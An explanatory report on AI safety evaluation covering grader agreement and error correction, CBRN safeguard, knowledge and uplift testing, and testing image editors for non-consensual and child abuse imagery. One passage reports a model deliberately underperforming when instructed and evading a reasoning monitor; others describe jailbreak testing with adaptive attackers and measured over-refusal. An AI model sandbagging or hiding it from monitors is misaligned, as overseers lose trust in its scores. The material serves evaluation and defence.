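Several studies from 2026 checked a model grader's judgments against human ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's labels. Two experts did the same with 100 counselling dialogues for *MHSafeEval*, a test of mental health safety. *AfriGuard* made the same kind of check for African languages, and *To Lie or Not to Lie?* did so for requests for misinformation. For *Chain of Risk*, three people and two models rated the severity of 80 samples from 1 to 5.

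| Study | Agreement between model grader and people |
|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | κ = 0.86 on unsafe compliance |
| *IndicSafe* | κ = 0.64 on average across categories |
| *MHSafeEval* | 78–87%, but κ only 0.33–0.39 |
| *AfriGuard* | More than 87% |
| *To Lie or Not to Lie?* | Typically above 85%, notably lower for Igbo |
| *Chain of Risk* | Same score for 86.7% of final responses |

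The figures are hard to compare because kappa depends on the mix of harmful and harmless outputs. The sample of 185 deliberately included extra unsafe responses, which tends to raise kappa. When the same study compared two model graders, they agreed on unsafe compliance in 95.2 per cent of cases, but kappa was only 0.67. The *MHSafeEval* grader caught 92 to 95 per cent of the replies that the experts called harmful, so its low kappa probably comes from disagreement about the harmless ones. Such a grader would miss few harmful replies but overstate the violation rate.

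*Chain of Risk* found that its models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that comparing a model with the pooled verdict of several disagreeing people can make the model look as good as a person. With a fairer baseline, people did better overall than models on all three benchmarks it examined. *Chain of Risk* avoids this problem because it compared individual graders in pairs, but 80 samples is a small basis for trusting a grader with thousands of outputs.

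How often graders agree depends heavily on the kind of content. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six model graders about 350 questions with a chatbot's answers, in English and five other languages. On English questions about violence and other overt harms, the graders agreed on whether the answer was safe 92 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74 per cent of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. One model flagged most of those answers on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. This was a difference in policy rather than a mistake, and a rubric that settled the point in advance might have prevented it. The study had no human verdicts, so it can show how consistent the graders were with each other but not which was right.

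Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of the verdicts of one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. In one case it rated a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. Other papers also report problems with multilingual grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3 for consistency across languages. In *AfriGuard*, switching to a different grader raised the measured refusal rate in African languages, possibly because the first grader cut off long texts.

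*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised safety graders with human labels on 6,642 outputs, most of them from adversarial attacks, and found that accuracy was often close to chance. In some cases nearly all the graders agreed on the wrong label, so a vote among several graders doesn't guarantee a correct one. The sample partly explains the low accuracy, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. All four graders also date from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy is unlikely to be this low on ordinary outputs. But red-team reports are built from flagged outputs, and an automated attack that tries thousands of times and stops at the first flag may well have found only a grader's mistake. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each forbidden request before counting a success.

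### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

An agreement rate counts a missed violation and a false alarm the same. To correct a violation rate for grading errors, testers need to measure the two kinds of error separately, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) did for safety graders when style changed.

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of true violations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are true violations, and it depends partly on how common violations are. A grader with high precision on a test set that is half violations may therefore have low precision on real traffic if violations are rarer there.

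MLCommons tuned its graders to miss few violations, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the graders therefore flag many harmless responses. The reference models' scores have the same bias, so it largely cancels out in most grades, which are set relative to those scores. The Excellent grade doesn't depend on the reference score, so the bias remains, and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would by itself use up all the violations that grade allows.

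Most classifiers produce a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off above which an output counts as flagged. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also flags more harmless outputs. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) discusses this choice for tools that detect AI-generated material, where a false positive can mean accusing an honest person of presenting AI-generated work as their own. Common summary scores such as accuracy and F1 combine false positives and missed detections into one number, which can hide how often false positives occur. Some studies therefore set the cut-off to give a very low false positive rate, such as 0.01 per cent, and report the true positive rate at that setting.

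Harm graders usually prioritize recall over precision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) puts recall first in order to detect all unsafe samples. The better choice depends on what happens after an output is flagged. If software automatically blocks flagged content, such as a customer's newsletter, false positives need to be rare. If a person reviews every flagged output before any action is taken, the team can accept many false positives to avoid missing a violation.

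### Correcting the violation rate

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, or 3 per cent. The flagged share p combines true violations that the grader caught and harmless outputs that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true violation rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity,

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88,

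or about 1.1 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The table shows the expected counts, rounded.

| | True violations | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 102 | 198 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 9,689 | 9,700 |

Precision is 102 / 300, so only 34 per cent of the flagged outputs are true violations, even though the grader classifies about 98 per cent of all outputs correctly.

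The corrected rate also has a margin of error. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent. In practice it has to estimate them from a validation set that people have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

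Here n is the number of outputs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and violating outputs in the validation set. With 500 harmless outputs and 100 violations, the interval widens to between 0 and 2.6 per cent. These figures omit the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add. Almost all the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity. If specificity were 0.97, false alarms alone would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero, while at 0.99 the corrected rate would be 2.2 per cent. Validating on 5,000 harmless outputs instead of 500 would narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent.

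Simulation is another way to account for this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, validated its model grader on 164 human-labelled pairs of review comments. It then redrew both the data and the grader's error rates 10,000 times and used the spread of the corrected results to calculate its interval.

When violations are this rare, human effort may be better spent grading test outputs directly than validating an automatic grader. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected method compares best with purely human grading when the true rate is near 50 per cent, and the rate in most safety tests is far from that. The validation set in the example took 600 human verdicts. If people had instead graded 600 randomly chosen test outputs and found seven violations, the interval would have been about 0.5 to 2.4 per cent, which is slightly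 narrower than the corrected interval and needs no correction.

A better plan is to have people read all 300 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the unflagged ones. They would confirm about 102 violations among the flagged outputs and probably find none among the others. That leaves at most about 97 undiscovered violations, so between 1 and 2 per cent of the 10,000 outputs break the policy.

### Validation on different content

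The correction still works if violations are more common in the validation set than in the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. The assumption often fails because a grader that handles blunt English abuse well may do badly with sarcasm, Telugu or the distorted text that some attacks produce.

Suppose the newsletter company measures its grader's specificity as 0.98 on version 3 of its chatbot. Version 4 has the same true violation rate of 1.1 per cent, but it quotes slurs more often when explaining why it won't repeat them. The grader flags some of these quotations as violations, so its specificity falls to 0.97. The share of outputs flagged rises from 3 to 4 per cent. If the company reuses the old figure of 0.98, it gets a corrected rate of 2.3 per cent and concludes that violations have doubled.

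Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, although the data were answers to exam questions rather than harmful content. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In biology, one grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, and using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction for grader error divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Fiedler therefore advises measuring J separately for each model and checking the difference before sharing error rates between them.

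A high J isn't enough when violations are rare. The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.88, but its interval reached zero when the validation set had only 500 harmless outputs. A negative corrected rate is a warning that the specificity figure may not apply to this content, because the grader flagged fewer outputs than its supposed false positive rate would produce on harmless text alone.

The measurement error model for MS-2.13-001 can fit on one page. It would give the grader's version, the content and languages in the validation set, the number of human verdicts, both error rates with their intervals, and the violation rate before and after correction. NIST tags the action for confabulation, information integrity and harmful bias, but not for CBRN or abusive content. NIST also advises using domain expertise for complex concepts such as hateful content, where the human verdicts used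 as the standard are open to dispute.

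## Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content

Most graders can recognise a slur or a wrong polling date, but few can tell whether an answer about a weapon is correct, and fewer still whether it would help anyone make one. Testers of CBRN content therefore rely on indirect evidence, and they often mix up three questions: whether the system releases information that its policy forbids, whether the model contains enough knowledge to be useful to an attacker, and whether people can do more with the model than without it.

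Tests of a model's safeguards, its knowledge and the practical help it gives can produce different results for the same model. A small model with no refusal training may answer every weapons question incorrectly, so it fails a safeguard test without endangering anyone. A leading model may refuse every request in the test and still have the knowledge of a good virologist, which anyone who gets past its safeguards can use. Even with all that information, a person may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

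Safeguard tests count the forbidden answers a model gives, knowledge benchmarks compare its answers with those of experts, and uplift studies compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

### Whether the safeguards hold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. An attacker program wrote half of them, and OpenAI had kept it out of the model's training so the model could not have learned that program's habits. The other test uses automated attackers that adapt to each answer, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI ran both tests without the filters it uses in production, so they measure only one layer of protection.

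The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain types of malicious request, though, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. This improvement came from the models with the strongest safeguards, and a deployer can't assume that its supplier's model is one of them.

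Biology is a hard subject for safeguards because many legitimate requests look suspicious. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart. It therefore sells one model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Results from testing the model's knowledge apply to both forms, but results from testing safeguards apply only to the form tested.

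### What the models know

The best-known public measure of CBRN-relevant knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which virologists wrote and reviewed. The questions cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. Blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Partly because the scoring is this strict, 36 expert virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent.

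Astra scored 55.8 per cent. OpenAI uses the VCT and three similar tests to decide whether a model reaches the level it calls High, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

| Test in OpenAI's card | Questions | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
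| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit, and on the 60-question test this moves Astra from below the experts to above them. The figures imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly and that OpenAI gave it credit for 16 refusals or partial answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refused questions instead. By that method Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still above the experts. A reader who sees only the raw score or only an adjusted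 one could draw the wrong conclusion.

The expert benchmarks are also unreliable. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best people who happened to take part. The one test on which Astra fell short covers well-known published protocols, which is odd if models are supposed to be strong on public text and weak on unwritten skill. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may no longer distinguish between strong models and is considering retiring them.

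Scores on "the VCT" from different companies may not be comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company had updated how it ran the test. Under the old method, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful, and the reversal is a good reason to ignore gaps of a few points.

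AISI has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model exceeded them by about 60 per cent. It is now largely settled that leading models have expert-level knowledge of biology, at least in a form that a written test can measure, but it is still unclear what people can do with that knowledge.

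### What people can do with the models

NIST's 2024 statement that language models gave little more help than a search engine rested on early uplift studies. RAND, an American research institute, asked red teams to plan hypothetical biological attacks with or without a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability showed no statistically significant difference between the two conditions. OpenAI gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies were reasonable, but they tested models that are now several generations old and are the wrong evidence for a current system.

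Three later studies compared novices who had models from 2025 or earlier with novices who had only the internet.

| Study | Task | Result for people with models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
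| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work, core sequence of tasks | 0.79 times the completion rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. The longest of the eight task sets allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had also attempted without AI.

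The study has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions online, and the researchers could not rule out that people in the control group used AI elsewhere. But only a lot of cheating or enthusiasm could produce a fourfold difference, and cheating in the control group would have made the difference smaller.

AISI's result is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference between the groups look larger than a ratio of probabilities would. If, hypothetically, 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent of the group with models had done so, or 2.7 times the share. AISI checked some protocols in a laboratory to make sure that its feasibility scores were meaningful.

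The largest of the three studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

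Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. Too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether models made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval in the table is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

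Other measures from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

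Participants in the first and last rows of the table used much the same generation of models. The results differ mainly because the tasks differ. A novice can copy a correct answer into a form, but handling living cells takes practice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Newer models appear to help more with planning. Anthropic ran a virology trial for its April 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's risk evaluations, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the best-equipped group. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial tested written work, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory result.

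### What the developers concluded

Developers have to decide how to treat a model before anyone can finish an eight-week trial of it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* card that it did "not have definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. It did the same with Astra in September 2026, based on the four tests above. Astra did not reach the next level, Critical, which covers helping experts develop new threats or completing the whole process without people. For three of the four tests of that level, OpenAI set the pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls those marks preliminary.

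Anthropic's two levels are similar. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A CB-2 model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, though it calls this a conservative choice and says nobody can be fully confident about it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment therefore focuses on whether the model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

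Most of the evidence on that point comes from people rather than benchmarks. Anthropic asked specialists to work through scenarios using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. An average would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful part of the result.

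In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a defensive problem in agriculture. Two of the five teams had expertise in the subject. They scored slightly higher than the others, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise can't measure uplift directly because every team had it.

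Anthropic decided against CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. In June 2026, Anthropic had called the same decision "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN under the company's own thresholds. Google has released stronger models since, so the result is useful mainly for showing that three large developers had become cautious by that date.

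The American testing centre CAISI, now CAISSI, has taken part in some of this work. An earlier Anthropic card lists biological red teaming with CAISI in its contents, and in late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American and British bodies' joint report of July 2026 on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which the UK institute lists among its publications, covers only cyber capabilities. Most public evidence from government on chemistry and biology comes from Britain.

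### Chatbots and biological design tools

In 2024 NIST treated chatbots and the specialised models that help design molecules or organisms as separate sources of risk. In the AI 800-1 draft, NIST says evaluating the specialised models typically requires different methods, and its advice on chemical and biological testing does not cover these models.

The boundary between general-purpose language models and specialised biological tools has become less clear. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Language models can also rebuild the specialised tools. SecureBio asked a version of Astra without biological safeguards to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for OpenAI's previous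 model. AISI has studied the same problem because it affects whether restricting access to such tools still works.

One possible safeguard for tools with public weights is to remove dangerous data before training. AISI found in October 2026 that this was effective and selective in protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it. A tester who examines only the chatbot's text could miss much of what a system can do with code, tools and a database. Both large developers now test some of these capabilities. Astra scored 0.528 on predicting a property of harmless viral shells used in gene therapy, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on a separate design task with genetic sequences.

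### Nuclear testing with government

Few companies can grade answers to nuclear questions, because the people who know whether an answer is right usually can't say so. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's warheads, has worked with Anthropic on safeguards for its Claude models. NNSA specialists tested the models in a secure setting and gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as reactors or nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In August 2025 it announced that the classifier had sorted conversations with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

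This division of labour was clever because it let the company build a classifier without the government publishing any secrets. But 96 per cent accuracy is a poor guide to performance on real traffic, where almost every nuclear question is innocent. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Reviewers would get about 100 false alarms for each real case. The result also covers only whether Anthropic can spot a worrying conversation. It provides no public evidence on how much information about nuclear weapons the model can produce, or on whether that information would help anyone.

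Radiological and nuclear risks have become less visible in public reports. The earlier Anthropic card has a section on them, but the card for Mythos 5.1 covers only chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's framework likewise has a category for biology and chemistry. A deployer whose supplier says it has tested for "CBRN" should ask whether the tests covered radiological and nuclear risks.

### Do the tests overstate the danger or understate it?

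People who think the scores overstate the danger point to what benchmarks leave out. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and participants with models chose the right materials no more often than those without. The trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a facility or combine the steps, as a real attacker would. NIST similarly separates technical barriers from operational ones, such as equipment, money and customer screening, which a model can't remove by giving advice.

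The opposing argument is that tests capture only what testers managed to get out of a model. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice. A determined group would have longer than the trial's eight weeks, could practise, and would now have much better models. Averages may also be the wrong measure. NIST suggests paying particular attention to the best performers, because a few very capable people could be dangerous even if the typical participant gains little.

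Tests can also understate danger because a model might do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, and in 2025 AISI had seen no sign of models underperforming spontaneously, but the result is still a reason for caution about relying on a low score.

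The two sides disagree more about which mistake would be worse than about the data. The sceptics are right that a high VCT score doesn't mean a novice can make a weapon, and their best evidence is the laboratory trial. But that trial can't rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and it used models from mid-2025. High scores have also become so common that they no longer rule anything out. On this evidence, it seems right to treat the leading models as able to help novices, as a precaution, even though nobody has shown this in a laboratory. A larger trial with current models, better-trained users and credit for partial progress would do more to settle the matter than another benchmark.

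### What an ordinary deployer can do

A company without cleared experts shouldn't try to find out whether a model can explain how to make a weapon. It would have to write dangerous questions without being competent to grade the answers, and it might end up storing dangerous answers. It can instead read its supplier's test results critically, check that its own product hasn't weakened the supplier's safeguards, and limit what the product can do.

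The deployer should check the supplier's report for the exact model version, whether safeguards were on, how the supplier treated refusals, and which experts the model was compared with. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting framework, to see what developers include and omit. The deployer can use such a framework as a list of questions for the supplier.

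If no report exists, as with many small open models, NIST suggests comparing the model with a better-studied one. A model that does significantly worse on laboratory questions than one already tested in uplift studies probably presents less risk. This reasoning works only if the studied model gave too little help to matter, because scoring below a dangerous model doesn't make another model safe. The reference model in NIST's example provided "sufficient uplift", which is presumably a slip for "insufficient".

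For its own tests, the deployer can license prompts from a specialist or use AILuminate's practice prompts on indiscriminate weapons. It should tell the supplier before testing, since developers sometimes suspend accounts that send such prompts. Graders only need to record whether the product refused. They should not judge whether an answer is correct or ask follow-up questions. The deployer should keep any answer that isn't a refusal in restricted storage and send it to the supplier.

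The newsletter company from the earlier examples could do all this in a few days. Suppose it sends 300 licensed prompts to both the supplier's model alone and the finished chatbot, and both refuse all of them. The upper bound on the chatbot's true violation rate is then about 1 per cent for prompts like these. This is good evidence that the system prompt hasn't badly weakened the refusals, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond to a skilled attacker. The company then sends 200 legitimate requests, such as a farm club's notice about storing pesticides and a school's article on the history of radiation, and the chatbot blocks 14 of them, or 7 per cent. That exceeds the company's 5 per cent limit for over-refusal, so it has to adjust its own filter and run both sets again.

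The easiest protection is for the company to switch off features its chatbot does not need. For a chatbot that writes newsletters, these include running code, searching scientific databases and reading long technical files. The company should leave the supplier's biological and chemical filters on, even if they occasionally block a gardening club's harmless requests.

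## Testing for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material

The newsletter company can leave weapons questions to its chatbot supplier, but it has to test its own image editor because it decides what users may upload and which edits to block. In some ways intimate images are easier to test than weapons content, because testers don't have to measure uplift and graders don't need scientific expertise to see what a picture shows. But whether an image is a violation can depend on facts it doesn't show, such as whether an adult consented or how old a young-looking person is. Most testers also cannot legally produce sexual images of children at all.

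### What NIST proposes

Section 5.6 of NIST AI 100-4, little more than a page long, contains NIST's fullest advice on this testing. It suggests red teaming throughout development and before release. At a minimum, developers can search the internet and their own systems for prompts that people are known to have used to seek abusive images, and see how the model responds. This gives a first estimate of how readily the model produces such images, and developers can then try to stop later versions from responding to the same prompts. NIST also suggests pairing the red team with a "blue team" that builds defences, and thinks an established protocol would help.

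NIST concedes that this approach has limits. A model that refuses every known prompt may still comply with a new one. Red teaming also takes resources that small developers may not have. And testing doesn't fix the faults it finds, so someone still has to alter the training data or another component. A lack of resources doesn't fully excuse a failure to test, at least for adult images, because a few plain requests can expose a serious fault.

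### Where a test looks

Testing can begin with the training data, which developers scan for sexual material using classifiers. They first measure, on labelled samples, how much of this material the classifiers catch and how often their flags are correct. Scanning is hard to do well at scale. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images and captions from the web, tried to remove explicit material, but researchers later found real CSAM in it.

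Next, the input filter checks the user's text and, in an image editor, the uploaded photograph. Some filters are classifiers and others are lists of banned words. NIST expects word lists to help less with NCII than with CSAM because consent is so difficult to determine. If a request passes the input filter, the model may still refuse it. An output filter, if there is one, checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

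Testers should record which safeguard stopped each request. If the input filter blocks all 200 requests in a test, the test provides no evidence about the output filter.

Image-editing models also need tests with uploaded photographs, because cleaning the training data gives little protection when the user supplies the likeness. NIST warns that a model may be able to make sexual images of real adults even if its training data shows them only fully clothed.

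Platforms also match images against databases of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, notes that the social network X listed hash matching among its measures against illegal content. A newly generated picture has no hash in the database until somebody reports it, so good hash-matching results are not evidence that the generator is safe.

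### Why a nudity classifier cannot see consent

NIST points out that a picture doesn't usually reveal consent, so even a perfect nudity classifier would make many mistakes if a tester used it to count NCII. Suppose a service that allows adult content produces 1,000 nude images in a day, and 150 of them show real people who didn't consent. The classifier flags all 1,000, but only 150 of those flags, or 15 per cent, are correct. It also misses every harmful picture that contains no nudity, such as a colleague edited into a bikini or, in an example from AI Forensics, a Muslim woman whose hijab has been edited out.

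Companies can test with photographs of consenting adults. Testers can tell the system that the person in the photograph has not consented and see whether it still makes the edit. NIST notes that someone may consent to the creation of an image but not to its distribution, so a written agreement should state which edits the company may attempt, who will see the results and when the company will delete them. The company has good reason to recruit paid volunteers from outside, because employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. A few volunteers can't represent everyone whose photograph users might upload, so the company should vary their age, skin colour and dress.

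Photographs of synthetic people are easier to obtain in large numbers, and testing with them doesn't require humiliating anyone. They work well for testing whether an image editor will undress a stranger, but they can't test protections for particular real people, and a generated face may resemble a real person. Every synthetic person in the test should be unmistakably adult, since a photograph of someone whose age is ambiguous could lead to an illegal output.

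The third answer is to leave consent out of the rule, as the newsletter company does. To apply its ban on sexualised edits, it can treat every uploaded photograph of a person as real. Graders then judge whether the edit made the person more exposed or more sexual, so a swimming club can brighten a photograph of its members in swimwear without breaking the rule.

A list of protected celebrities would cover few victims. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report on Grok, found public figures in only 6 per cent of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X. It also found that 97.5 per cent of users who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post. This gives some evidence about consent, although the figure covers all kinds of requests and the person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it. A system can still detect when a user asks it to edit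 a picture that someone else posted, and testers can check whether it takes this into account.

### Medical, artistic and educational images

Filters for sexual images sometimes block legitimate images and miss explicit ones. NIST links to a 2023 news report that the image generator Midjourney had tried to block pornography by banning words about the human reproductive system, which could also block illustrations for a biology lesson. NIST also cites research in which standard "not safe for work" filters failed to remove some explicit images from training data.

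NIST found little public information on how developers train output filters or what those filters block. A deployer therefore can't assume that its supplier has measured how often the filter wrongly blocks the kinds of images the deployer's customers use.

In an invented test, the newsletter company sends its editor 400 legitimate images, 100 from each of four kinds of customer. The editor blocks one picture from an open-water swimming club, two paintings from an art society, two diagrams from a school and 19 photographs from a breastfeeding charity. The overall rate is 6 per cent, and even the upper end of its margin of error, about 9 per cent, is within the company's limit of 10. But the charity loses almost one picture in five, which makes the product much less useful to it. Reporting the rate for each group would reveal this. Lowering the filter's sensitivity for everyone might let through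 forbidden edits, so the company would do better to retrain the filter on medical images or have a person review the charity's blocked pictures.

### Lawful substitutes for CSAM tests

Testers can't use a consenting volunteer or a synthetic child to test for CSAM, because the output could be illegal either way. In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). That figure counts material the analysts assessed, so it can't be used to estimate how often any particular system fails.

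The main substitute is to test lawful abilities separately. This relies on compositional generation, the ability of image models to combine visual concepts that never appeared together in their training data. NIST reasons that a model may be able to produce sexual images of children if it can produce both adult sexual content and photorealistic images of children, and combines other concepts well. Removing CSAM from the training data may therefore not be enough to prevent the model from generating it.

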